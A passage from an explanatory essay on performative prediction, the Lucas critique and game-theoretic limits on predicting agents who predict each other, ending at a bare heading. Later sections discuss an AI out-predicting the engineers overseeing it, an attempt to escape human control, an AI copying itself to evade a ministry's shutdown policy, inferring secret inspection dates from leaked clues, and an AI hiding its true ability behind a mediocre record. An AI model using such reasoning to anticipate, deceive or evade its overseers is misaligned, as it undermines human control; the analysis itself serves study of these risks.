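Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate *learning*, which means fitting the current data better, from *steering*, which means changing the data so that it is easier to forecast. If people kept behaving as they do under the stable model, changing the forecast from 75% to 83.3% would worsen the score from 0.1875 to 0.1944. But the new forecast also changes their behaviour, which improves the score to 0.1833. Training that rewards a system for its accuracy in use can therefore also reward it for making people more predictable.

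A stable model may be much worse than the best one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, emphasise this, and Perdomo later proved that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have the highest average loss of all the alternatives. Imagine a start-up that will succeed half the time if a respected forecaster gives it a 50% chance, but will certainly fail if she gives it none, because investors will leave. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second a score of 0. Since her record at 50% never contradicts her, she has no reason to try anything else. (The founders would presumably prefer that she didn't.)

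### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which retraining reaches a stable model. It uses three numbers:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how strongly people react. Changing the parameters by some amount moves the data by at most ε times that amount. The theorem measures the movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
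- The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature the loss can have. A loss with a high γ has a sharply defined minimum.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model θₛ, and after k rounds of retraining

‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖.

The reasoning is similar to that for turnout. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best-fitting model then moves by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio, often written ρ, is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one.

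The turnout examples use squared error, so β and γ are both 2 and ρ equals the strength of the reaction, which is 0.5 in the first town and 1.2 in the second. Starting from 0.8, the first forecaster gets within a tenth of a percentage point of her fixed point after nine corrections. If ρ were 0.99, the same improvement could take up to 556 corrections under the theorem.

The theorem also depends on all of its conditions. Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining never settles because the loss is not strongly convex, the loss is not smooth, or ε is at least γ/β. When the conditions do hold and the loss also changes only gradually with the data, every stable model is close to every optimal one, and the maximum distance between them is proportional to ε.

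Stronger reactions can make a stable model hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that once ρ can be even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for doing that. The difficulty comes from many parameters affecting one another, which is why the second town's single number was easy to find.

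Mixing several models avoids this obstacle. Farina and Perdomo call a mixture stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that a broad class of learning methods leads to stable mixtures, even when people react in jumps. The riot forecaster can use one of these methods by publishing the average of all past outcomes instead of only the latest. Starting from 1, her forecasts run

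1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, ...

and they settle around one half instead of swinging between 0 and 1 forever.

That approach may require many deployments. In a later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to roughly d log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the allowed error. This helps a company that can release only a few dozen models a year, because the number of deployments grows slowly as the allowed error shrinks. But it also grows with d, and large neural networks have billions of parameters. The result also requires a convex loss, which such networks don't have.

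Hardt instead adds a penalty for large forecasts, which can make retraining settle even when people react strongly. In the second town, a penalty that divides each new forecast by 1.8 makes the forecasts converge on 40%, but turnout is then 72%, so the final forecast is 32 points too low. A forecaster who knows the size of the penalty and the reaction can work back to the accurate forecast of 54.5%, but anyone who takes the published 40% literally will be misled.

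The basic framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Some later theorems relax this assumption, but a planner's most serious problem may be that people learn what it is doing and respond differently the next time.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about government policy. Economists were using past data to estimate how people responded to policy, and using the estimates to advise on new policies. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do. When the policy changes, people eventually revise their expectations and change their plans, so a regularity learned under the old policy can fail under the new one. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, and Perdomo describes it as a turning point in macroeconomic theory.

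A standard illustration uses inflation. Suppose firms hire more when prices rise faster than people expected, because wages agreed in advance lag behind, so that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in percentage points. For years inflation varies around 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist who studies those years will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. She advises the government to raise inflation to 6% and predicts that unemployment will fall to 3%. It may do so at first, but once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%. Her data were accurate, but they came from a period when higher inflation was a surprise.

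An AI that learns from past behaviour and then acts at scale faces the same problem. Imagine one that negotiates with suppliers. In its training data, suppliers usually cut their prices when a buyer threatens to leave, because 80% of threats are real. The AI learns to threaten in every negotiation, although its clients have another supplier only 10% of the time. Suppliers can't tell which buyers use it, and they give way only if they think a threat is more likely than not to be real. If the AI makes a share s of all threats, the proportion that are real is

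0.8(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.8 − 0.7s.

This falls below one half when s passes 43%. Until then, the AI's threats work as well as before. After that, suppliers who understand the new odds refuse every buyer, including those whose threats are genuine. Real suppliers would differ from one another and take time to notice the change, so the threats would probably become less effective gradually.

A small experiment wouldn't reveal this. If the developers randomly assigned the threat to 1% of negotiations, they would correctly find that it caused suppliers to cut prices, but that forecast would hold only while few buyers used the threat. Human negotiators usually adopt a tactic one at a time, whereas thousands of copies of an AI can start using it in the same week.

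The AI might avoid the mistake by modelling why suppliers give in. If it knew they were judging whether threats were real, it could work out the 43% limit in advance. Economists responded similarly to Lucas by building models from people's goals and constraints, which they hoped would still hold after a change of policy. Many of these models use *rational expectations*, John Muth's 1961 assumption that people's expectations are right on average given the information they have. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* traces Muth's idea to the 1954 proofs, but adds that Simon and Modigliani themselves had a low opinion of it.

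The AI might use rational expectations to predict how suppliers will eventually respond to its bluffs, but not how soon they will respond that way. They might catch on after ten bluffs or after a thousand, and records from a time when most threats were real contain little evidence about which. The AI can retrain once suppliers start refusing, but by then it has lost the advantage it planned to use.

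### Keeping the forecast secret

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't affect events. An AI could keep its forecasts secret to stop people from reacting to them directly, but a planner makes forecasts in order to act on them, and other people may see its actions. A loan applicant can be harmed by a risk score she never sees, because the bank uses it to set her interest rate.

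People can also infer a secret forecast from what its owner does. Suppose 5% of banks are in trouble. An AI secretly assesses each bank where it holds money, and withdraws the money from 90% of the troubled banks and 2% of the sound ones. If other depositors know this record and see a withdrawal, the probability that the bank is in trouble rises from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 70%.

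Depositors may then rush to withdraw their own money, and even a sound bank can fail if enough of them do. The AI's forecast is no longer private, and it may help cause what it predicted.

The more accurate the AI's forecasts are, the more its actions reveal. If it withdrew from 10% of sound banks instead of 2%, a withdrawal would raise the probability of trouble to only 32%. People also infer more from the actions of a forecaster with a reputation for being right than from those of one they have learned to ignore. An AI that looked omniscient would therefore have particular trouble keeping its forecasts secret, unless it could hide its actions or make them look routine.

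Secrecy also doesn't stop the suppliers from reacting, because they never saw the forecast. They reacted to how often the AI failed to carry out its threats.

### AI traders on prediction markets

Prediction markets are a current example. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and sellers offer 1,000 contracts at each price from 60 cents up, in one-cent steps. An AI that thinks the event has a 70% chance can profitably buy every contract priced below 70 cents. If its estimate is right, its expected profit is $550, compared with $1,000 if it could have bought all 10,000 contracts at 60 cents. The cheapest remaining contract now costs 70 cents, so the AI has in effect published its forecast by trading on it.

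AI forecasters trade on such markets, but the evidence that they move prices is weak. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets because some of his customers use it when deciding on trades. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, predicts that AI systems will soon dominate Kalshi and Polymarket. Both men sell AI forecasts, and neither gives a measurement of their effect on prices. Preseen's other co-founder made a large profit on Kalshi, but that doesn't show how far his trades moved prices.

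In the most detailed public trial, reported in *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market, and the researchers judged the trades too small to affect prices materially. All six models lost between 16% and 31% of their starting money. On Polymarket, where they traded for a shorter time, the average loss was 1.1%.

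Those models are no longer the best, and they had little of the scaffolding that specialised forecasting systems use. They also could have lost money even if their forecasts were good. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a benchmark on which language models' probabilities were about as good as the market's, but the models didn't break even when they traded. To make a profit, a trader has to be more accurate than the price by enough to cover its costs, and has to choose sensible stakes.

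Even a large effect on prices wouldn't show that AI forecasts were changing the events themselves. The price of a contract on tomorrow's rainfall doesn't affect the rain, but if the price of a contract on a company's default rose, lenders who saw it could refuse to renew the company's loans. Neither the founders' remarks nor the trading trials provide a case in which that happened.

If Veselovsky is right, the AI systems' trades will also help the people watching them. Someone with no forecasting software could infer from the market price much of what the systems expect, and would be harder to surprise.

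## Predicting someone who is predicting you

Morgenstern illustrated his case against economic forecasting with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is fleeing London by train, and his enemy Professor Moriarty is following on a faster one. Holmes can stay on to Dover, where a boat will take him to the Continent, or get off early at Canterbury. Moriarty must choose between the same two stations, and he will kill Holmes if they meet. Dover is the obvious choice for Holmes, but if Moriarty expects him there, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. If Moriarty foresees that too, he will stop at Canterbury, and Holmes should stay on to Dover. However many steps ahead Holmes reasons, Moriarty can catch him by reasoning one step further.

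Holmes and Moriarty can't both forecast correctly. Moriarty gets off where he expects Holmes to, while Holmes avoids the station where he expects Moriarty. If both forecasts were right, the two men would have to end up at the same station and at different ones.

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann returned to the chase in their 1944 book on game theory. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover while Moriarty waits at Canterbury. He gets 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while he rides on to Dover, because Holmes has then survived but not yet escaped. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability q, Moriarty's average score is

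Dover: 100q

Canterbury: −50q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 150q.

The two are equal when q is 40%, and any other q would let Moriarty score more. By a similar calculation, Moriarty should go to Dover 60% of the time. They then meet with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. According to Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*, the book concludes that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London.

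These mixed strategies end the regress, but Moriarty can know Holmes's probabilities exactly and still not know where Holmes will get off. The solution also requires each man to know what every outcome is worth to the other.

### An agent that does the opposite

Holmes would be sure to survive if he could work out which station Moriarty expected him to choose and then go to the other one. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, by the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), argues that this strategy makes some choices impossible to predict, however much the forecaster knows.

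Imagine a forecaster with a file of information about a woman who must turn left or right. Scriven's argument needs three conditions:

- She cares more about proving the forecaster wrong than about which way she turns.
- She knows what is in the file.
- She has time, before she must choose, to work out what the file implies about her choice.

The proof then takes five steps:

1. Assume the file implies that she will turn left.
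2. The forecaster therefore forecasts "left".
3. She does the same calculation and also gets "left".
4. She turns right.
5. The file therefore implied something false.

The same steps work with left and right swapped. So the file either contains an error or doesn't imply any forecast of her choice, even if it contains every fact about her.

Mathematicians call this kind of proof a *diagonal* argument, and it is easiest to see with programs. For any program F that reads a complete description of an agent and answers "left" or "right", we can build an agent D that runs F on D's own description and turns the other way, so F is wrong about D. A programmer can repair F so that it gets D right, but we can then use the repaired program to build a new agent that it gets wrong. Scriven compares this to Gödel's theorem, which shows that however we strengthen certain formal systems, there is always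 some formula they can't prove.

Reversing the forecast doesn't help, because the woman then copies and defies the reversed forecast. Nor does switching to probabilities, as the economist John Nachbar (1996) shows in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. An agent built to defy a forecaster can turn left whenever the forecast gives "left" a probability of 50% or less, and right otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points, so no fixed forecasting rule can get a Brier score below 0.25, which is the score for saying 50% every time.

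Scriven's first condition is demanding, because the person being predicted must value surprising the forecaster more than the gap between her best option and her worst. If turning right would cost her £100 and surprising the forecaster is worth £10 to her, she will turn left whatever the forecast is. Few commuters would change trains just to prove a transport planner wrong. In a conflict, though, an opponent can use a correct forecast to do damage, so avoiding being predicted may be worth a great deal.

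One objection is that if the forecaster knew everything about her, she would have to do what he forecast. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. Someone who knows little about him guesses which way he will turn his head and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing forecaster would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is only 1 in 1,024. Since he defied every guess, he almost certainly defied at least one that an all-knowing forecaster would have made.

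Scriven applied the result even to God, who could know what such a person will do only by keeping that knowledge from her or by taking away her ability to want to defy it. An AI trying to look omniscient has the same problem, because someone who can see its forecast of her next act and wants to falsify it will always find it wrong.

The argument doesn't apply to a forecaster who has information that the person he is predicting doesn't know about, as long as it stays hidden. He may reveal it each time he acts on it, so Scriven advises him to save it until he can make a very large gain. If an AI followed that advice, a long record of mediocre performance would be only weak evidence that it could do no better.

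### Who finishes calculating first

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson soon pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the proof requires both the forecaster and the woman to finish their calculations, which Scriven never showed was possible.

The forecaster has to work out her choice, which depends on everything she calculates. To defy him, she has to work out his forecast, which likewise depends on all his calculations. If simulating a calculation always takes more work than doing it, each needs to be able to do more computing than the other, which is impossible. Lewis and Richardson use the name *Compatibility Premise* for the assumption that both can finish, and they see no reason to accept it. They compare the situation to an arms race, in which there may be no pair of arsenals that satisfies both countries.

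Suppose she can carry out ten billion steps of calculation before she must choose, and he can carry out a hundred billion. He can simulate all of her steps, including whatever she does when she runs out of time, so he forecasts her correctly. If she can instead carry out a trillion steps, he runs out of time before he can simulate them all. He then has to guess, and she may be able to work out his guess.

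Part of Scriven's result still holds. For every forecaster, there is some possible agent it can't predict. But this doesn't mean that any single agent is unpredictable to every forecaster. Leaving aside physical randomness, a forecaster with enough extra computing power could predict any agent whose own computing power is limited.

Scriven could instead have imagined a woman who can calculate without limit and postpones her choice until she finishes. But then the forecaster could calculate without limit too. Neither would finish unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

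Their reply applies only when she has to work out the forecast for herself. If she sees it on a screen, she needs no computing power to turn the other way, so a faster forecaster gains nothing. How much computing each side needs also depends on what shortcuts exist. For example, someone who always turns left when she is late for work is easy to forecast without simulating her thoughts.

### Learning to predict from past moves

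In these arguments, the forecaster starts with a full description of the other agent. In most conflicts, each has to learn about the other from the other's past actions. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that two agents learning this way can come to predict each other accurately.

In their model, players repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoff from each outcome and starts by assigning probabilities to the strategies the others might be using. A *strategy* here is a complete plan that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible sequence of past moves. The players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose whatever maximises their expected total payoff, with later rounds counting for less.

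The theorem also requires a *grain of truth*: each player must initially give some positive probability, however small, to what the other player actually does. If all the players meet this condition, they eventually predict the course of play accurately, and their behaviour comes to resemble an equilibrium.

Nina and Tom are playing matching pennies. Nina thinks there is a 99.9% chance that Tom is tossing a fair coin and a 0.1% chance that he is alternating between heads and tails, starting with heads. He is alternating. A fair coin would have only a 50% chance of producing each of his moves, so every round doubles Nina's odds that he is alternating. She thinks this is 51% likely after ten rounds and 99.9% likely after twenty.

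Something similar holds when Tom's true strategy involves chance. If Nina gave it an initial probability of w, her beliefs give any sequence of moves at least w times the probability that the true strategy gives it. Her total logarithmic score can therefore never fall more than ln(1/w) behind that of someone who knew the strategy from the start. In a game with two moves, the expected gap in each round is at least twice the squared error of her forecast, so over the whole game

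expected total squared error ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

If w is one in a million, the limit is 6.9. Nina will then be off by more than 10 percentage points in fewer than 700 rounds on average, even if the game never ends. That would be good enough for a trading program that makes thousands of decisions a day, but of little use to a planner who meets a minister five times, because the formula allows the worst errors to come first.

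### Why the grain of truth is hard to guarantee

Tom won't keep alternating once he notices that Nina is exploiting it. If he is trying to win, his full strategy includes how he will respond to her. Nina needs to have given that full strategy some probability from the beginning, and Tom needs to have done the same for hers.

Players can't give every possible strategy a positive probability, because there are more strategies than even an infinite list can contain, so they have to leave some out. Nachbar asked whether they could choose a reasonable set of strategies, give each one some probability, and be sure that the set also contained their own best strategies. He considers a set reasonable, and calls it *neutral*, if it doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats the players and their moves alike, and includes trivial variants of every strategy in it.

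One example is the set of all strategies that fit in a thousand-line program. Suppose Nina and Tom each give some probability to every strategy in this set.

1. Pick any program in the set that involves no randomness, and let Tom use it.
2. If Nina ran the same program on the same past moves, she would show the same side as Tom in every round and win every time.
3. Tom gave Nina's use of that program some probability, so after enough losses he would be able to predict her next move, and he would do better by changing his own.
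4. His original program never makes that change, so it can't be his best strategy.

The same argument rules out every other program in the set, including those that use randomness. A strategy that randomly mixes several plans is best only if each of those plans is also best, and Nachbar assumes that the set contains at least one non-random version of each mixture. So Tom's best strategy needs more than a thousand lines, and Nina gave it zero probability. Nina has the same problem, because the program that beats hers is a copy with heads and tails swapped. If the limit were a million lines, their best strategies would need more than a million.

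In the abstract of the published version (1997), Nachbar concludes that each player will choose a strategy the opponent was certain would not be played. The result holds in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however patient the players are, and in many other games if they care little enough about the future. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises it.

Nachbar claims only that failure can't be ruled out, so the players' forecasts may still succeed. Tom might follow a plan Nina never considered but happen to make the same moves as a plan she did consider. Players can also succeed if they start with beliefs that fit each other's strategies, but then they already have much of what they were supposed to learn.

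### Matching pennies with slightly uncertain payoffs

In ordinary matching pennies, Nina and Tom could avoid these difficulties by both playing 50/50 and expecting the same of each other, because each knows exactly what the other wants. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows what happens when they don't quite know. In the paper's example, the players win ice-cream cones, milk shakes, cokes and bags of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

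A small change to the points has the same effect. Before the first round, chance slightly raises or lowers what each outcome is worth to each player. The new values last for the whole game, and each player sees only his or her own. Let Tom now get 1.003 points for winning with heads, while his other payoffs stay at 1 and −1. If he thinks Nina will show heads with probability p, his average winnings are

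heads: 1.003(1 − p) − p = 1.003 − 2.003p

tails: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

These are equal, and Tom is willing to toss a coin, only if his forecast p is exactly 2.003/4.003, or about 50.0375%. At 50.03% he will certainly show heads, and at 50.04% he will certainly show tails.

It almost certainly won't. Tom's forecast can depend only on his initial beliefs and the past moves. He can't learn anything about Nina's next move from his own payoffs, because she doesn't know them. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of past moves, so there are at most that many possible forecasts. But his payoffs could have taken any values in a continuous range. The chance that any of these forecasts exactly matches the number his payoffs require is zero, and this remains true after any number of rounds.

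Nina is in the same position, so in every round each of them shows one side for certain. They face the same problem as Holmes and Moriarty. If each gave a probability well above half to the other's actual move, Nina would show the same side as Tom and Tom would show the opposite side from Nina, which can't both happen. So in every round, at least one of them gives the other's actual move a probability of about half or less.

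The economist James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Players who look ahead are harder to analyse, because they might settle into complicated patterns that both can predict. Foster and Young rule this out as follows:

1. Assume both players forecast well for a long stretch. One player's winnings are almost exactly the other's losses, and each can come close to breaking even by tossing a fair coin. So neither can expect to win much.
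2. If either player almost always showed the same side in one of those rounds, the other would foresee it and expect a substantial win. So both must be choosing at random in every round of the stretch.
3. They will do so only if both options have exactly equal value to them, round after round. The chance that their payoffs allow this is zero.

The theorem therefore covers any initial beliefs, any way of learning from observed moves and any degree of patience, as long as the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. According to a preprint, someone makes a bad forecast in almost every round, but the published abstract contains only the weaker claim that this happens in a positive fraction of rounds.

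The result depends on players acting on even the smallest expected gain. When Tom forecasts 50.04% and shows tails instead of tossing a coin, he expects to gain about 0.00005 points. If both players tossed a coin whenever their options were that close, they would lose almost nothing, and each could correctly forecast 50% for the other. Later researchers, including Foster and Young themselves, found fairly simple learning rules that lead to equilibrium in every finite game.

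A bystander can also predict players who can't predict each other. Under a rule called *fictitious play*, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing heads as often as before, and picks the best response. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, even though neither player learns to predict the other's next move. A bystander who knew the rule and both players' payoffs could predict every move without disturbing the game.

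### Oracles that answer at random

Diagonal arguments work because a program can take a definite forecast and contradict it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this by letting the forecast itself be random. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Will this program show heads with probability greater than p?", even if the program consults the same oracle. For programs that always finish, it follows three rules:

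- If the true probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the true probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the true probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Suppose a program D asks the oracle whether D itself will show heads with probability greater than 50%, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always said yes, because D would never show heads, and wrong if it always said no, because D would always show heads. If the oracle says yes with probability r, D shows heads with probability 1 − r. The only value that satisfies all three rules is r = 50%, because D then shows heads exactly half the time, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random.

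The proof that such an oracle can exist for all programs at once uses a fixed-point theorem, much like the 1954 proofs about published forecasts. Unlike those proofs, this one allows for sudden jumps, because the oracle can give random answers.

Holmes and Moriarty can use the oracle too. Moriarty asks whether Holmes is more than 40% likely to go to Dover, and goes there himself if the answer is yes. Holmes asks whether Moriarty is more than 60% likely to go to Dover, and gets off at Canterbury if the answer is yes. The oracle's answers are consistent only if it says yes to each of them 60% of the time, independently. Moriarty then goes to Dover 60% of the time and Holmes 40% of the time, as in the 1944 solution. More generally, players who use a reflective oracle to choose their best responses to one another play an equilibrium. But the oracle doesn't tell Moriarty where Holmes will get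 off, and the chance that they meet is still 48%.

### Players who can include each other

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses these oracles to build the kind of set Nachbar was looking for, though not a neutral one. The set contains every strategy that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. These programs can be listed, so a player can give each one some probability. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that a player's best response to such beliefs is also in the set. Two such players therefore have a grain of truth about each other, even though they are equally powerful.

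Players with a reflective oracle escape Nachbar's argument because their best strategies can depend on the oracle's random answers. Nachbar assumed that the set contained a non-random version of each such strategy, which an opponent could then copy or reverse. With the oracle, no program on the list can always predict the random answers another player will get.

This doesn't contradict Foster and Young either. They showed that prediction fails for almost all payoffs in a continuous range. A list of programs, even an infinite one, can describe only a vanishingly small share of those payoffs, and the theorem doesn't cover a share that small.

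If the players also don't know the rules of the game, they may stop exploring too early and never discover a better way to play. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve this with *Thompson sampling*. A player randomly picks an explanation of the world, favoring better-supported ones, and acts for a while as if it were true before picking again. Players who do this come close to equilibrium even in unknown games.

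None of these players could run on a real computer, because no ordinary program can answer every question put to a reflective oracle. The 2016 construction needs somewhat less, since its oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one. But there is no general way to tell when it has settled. If Moriarty had to choose a station within the hour, the program might give him an answer it would later change.

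Two papers from 2025 extend this work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) covers every game whose rules a program can carry out, including games in which players take turns. The strategies are again limit-computable, and some of them come close to equilibrium even when the players don't know the game.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) describes agents that predict their own future actions as well as those of others. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, which can lead to cooperation where standard players would betray each other. In the most idealised version, the agents start from a *Solomonoff prior*, which gives some probability to every explanation that a program can express and favours simpler ones. These agents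 can predict one another consistently at every level of reasoning about what the other predicts, but real computers can only approximate the prior.

### When one side is far ahead

None of these theorems rules out an AI that predicts people much better than they predict it. Foster and Young prove that at least one player fails to learn, but it could be the same player every time. If an AI forecast Tom's moves correctly 75% of the time, it would win half a point per round, and the theorem would still hold because Tom never learned to predict the AI. With the same accuracy, Moriarty would raise his chance of catching Holmes from 48% to 75%. The advantage would last until the person being forecast noticed and changed how he chose.

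Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven suggests that such an advantage could last a long time. An unaided person can't redo the calculations of a large AI model, so if she can't see its forecast, she can't reliably do the opposite. But if the engineers who run the AI have a copy of the model and everything it has observed, they can run the copy to get the forecast. They then meet Scriven's conditions, as long as the copy finishes before they have to act. The AI could try to allow for this, but it would have to predict what the engineers would do after seeing the result, including any further runs of the copy. To be sure of succeeding, it would need more computing power than they have.

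The impossibility theorems are also of little help in judging how a single conflict would turn out. Nachbar's theorem and Foster and Young's concern games that go on forever, whereas an attempt to escape human control might depend on a few decisions. An AI could predict those correctly without any guarantee that it would. Even an AI that met all of Kalai and Lehrer's conditions could mispredict them, because those conditions guarantee accuracy only in the long run.

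In many conflicts, unlike in matching pennies, at least one side wants the other to predict it correctly. For example, a ministry that has firmly decided to shut down an AI if it copies itself to another server will want the AI to know that, because the better the AI forecasts the ministry's response, the less likely it is to copy itself.

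## Secrecy, randomness and false signals

The players in those theorems are only trying to do well for themselves, but people can also try to spoil a forecast. A ministry that inspects data centres can keep its plans secret, choose the dates at random, or plant false signs of an inspection, though each of these has drawbacks for the ministry.

### What a secret protects

Suppose the ministry decides in private each evening whether to send inspectors the next morning. It sends them on 30% of mornings, with no pattern. An AI that knows this record but can't observe the decisions can do no better than forecast 30% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it has to answer yes or no, it will be right 70% of the time by always saying no. A more intelligent AI would do no better with the same data, because the data don't include the ministry's decision for the next morning.

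Secrecy does little to protect choices that are already easy to predict. If the ministry inspected on 97% of mornings, an AI that saw nothing would still score about 0.03.

Secrets also leave traces. Suppose the ministry's transport office books a minibus before 80% of inspections and, for other trips, on 20% of mornings without an inspection. An AI that can read the bookings would estimate a 63% chance of an inspection when it sees a booking and 10% when it doesn't. Its expected score would fall to 0.14. Five clues of that quality, with independent errors, would lower it to 0.04. The ministry could easily hide one clue, but a machine can combine dozens of weak ones that a human spy wouldn't bother to collect.

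Telling fewer people leaves fewer traces. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 2% chance of letting it slip, ten people keep it 82% of the time and fifty keep it 36% of the time. But the people left out can't prepare for the inspection or point out a mistake in the plan. The ministry can also put off the decision until morning, so that there is no decision to leak before then.

### Why people need dice

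The ministry could roll a ten-sided die at dawn and send inspectors only on a 1, 2 or 3. Before the roll, the AI could read every email in the building and still forecast only a 30% chance of an inspection.

People usually do badly when they try to be random without dice. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) reports that students in laboratory games that reward unpredictability choose the options in the wrong proportions and let earlier choices affect later ones. A common fault is switching too often, as if two heads in a row meant tails was due.

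Professional athletes have more practice and more to lose. In football, a penalty kicker and a goalkeeper each have to pick a side at almost the same moment. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, a set of course slides, give simplified scoring rates based on 1,417 professional penalties:

| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker shoots right | 93% | 70% |

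If the goalkeeper goes left with probability g, the kicker scores with probability 0.95 − 0.37g by shooting left and 0.70 + 0.23g by shooting right. The two probabilities are equal when g is about 42%. By the same method, the kicker should shoot left 38% of the time, and he scores about 80% of his penalties whatever the goalkeeper does. A goalkeeper who could foresee every shot would cut his success rate to 65%.

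Real kickers come close to this ideal. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that players' success rates didn't differ detectably between strategies and that their choices didn't depend on earlier ones. Gauriot and colleagues point out that the analysis doesn't account for differences between the goalkeepers each kicker faced. A kicker may also find it easier to avoid a pattern when his penalties are days or weeks apart.

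A tennis player chooses a direction for about a hundred serves in a match, all against the same opponent. In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders studied about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship matches. Servers won equally often on both sides, as game theory predicts, but they switched sides more often than they would have by choosing randomly. Gauriot and colleagues repeated the test with nearly 500,000 serves. The men's winning rates again fitted the theory closely, as did the women's when the receiver was highly ranked. Both men and women still switched too often, though higher-ranked men did so less.

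The average correlation between one serve's direction and the next was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. For a player who uses both sides equally, that means switching about 54% or 57.5% of the time instead of 50%. (The paper's own illustration gives 58% and 66%, but only for serves that follow one to the right, and it treats a serve after one to the left as a fair coin toss. Such a player wouldn't use both sides equally.)

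Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, dispute the finding about winning rates. They include serves aimed at the receiver's body and allow for the score and the two previous serves. In their analysis, most elite servers could win more often by changing where they serve. They estimate that Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic didn't adapt. They don't recommend the change, because it follows a fixed pattern that a receiver would eventually learn. They also suggest that some of the dependence between serves comes from "muscle memory", so it need not be a strategic mistake.

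Machine learning has so far had only modest success at predicting these choices. *Predicting Tennis Serve Directions with Machine Learning* (Zhu and Naikar, 2026) predicted which of three directions a first serve would take, and was right about 49% of the time for men and 44% for women. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, but always naming a player's favourite direction could do much better. Three of the paper's methods had identical scores on Dominic Thiem's serves, 55% from one side of the court and 58% from the other, as they would if all three always named his favourite direction.

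Small habits can still do significant harm when they recur. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt studied more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays, and found that teams switched too often from one type of pitch or play to another. By their rough estimate, a baseball team that corrected this and its other errors in choosing pitches could win up to two more games a year.

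Skill at randomising may not carry over to new situations. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, reported that professional footballers randomised well in a laboratory game, and much better than students did. But according to Gauriot and colleagues, a later team couldn't replicate the result, and Wooders argued that the original data didn't support it. A die requires no such skill. Its past rolls don't help anyone predict the next one, and the person rolling it can set whatever odds she likes.

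### One team and two sites

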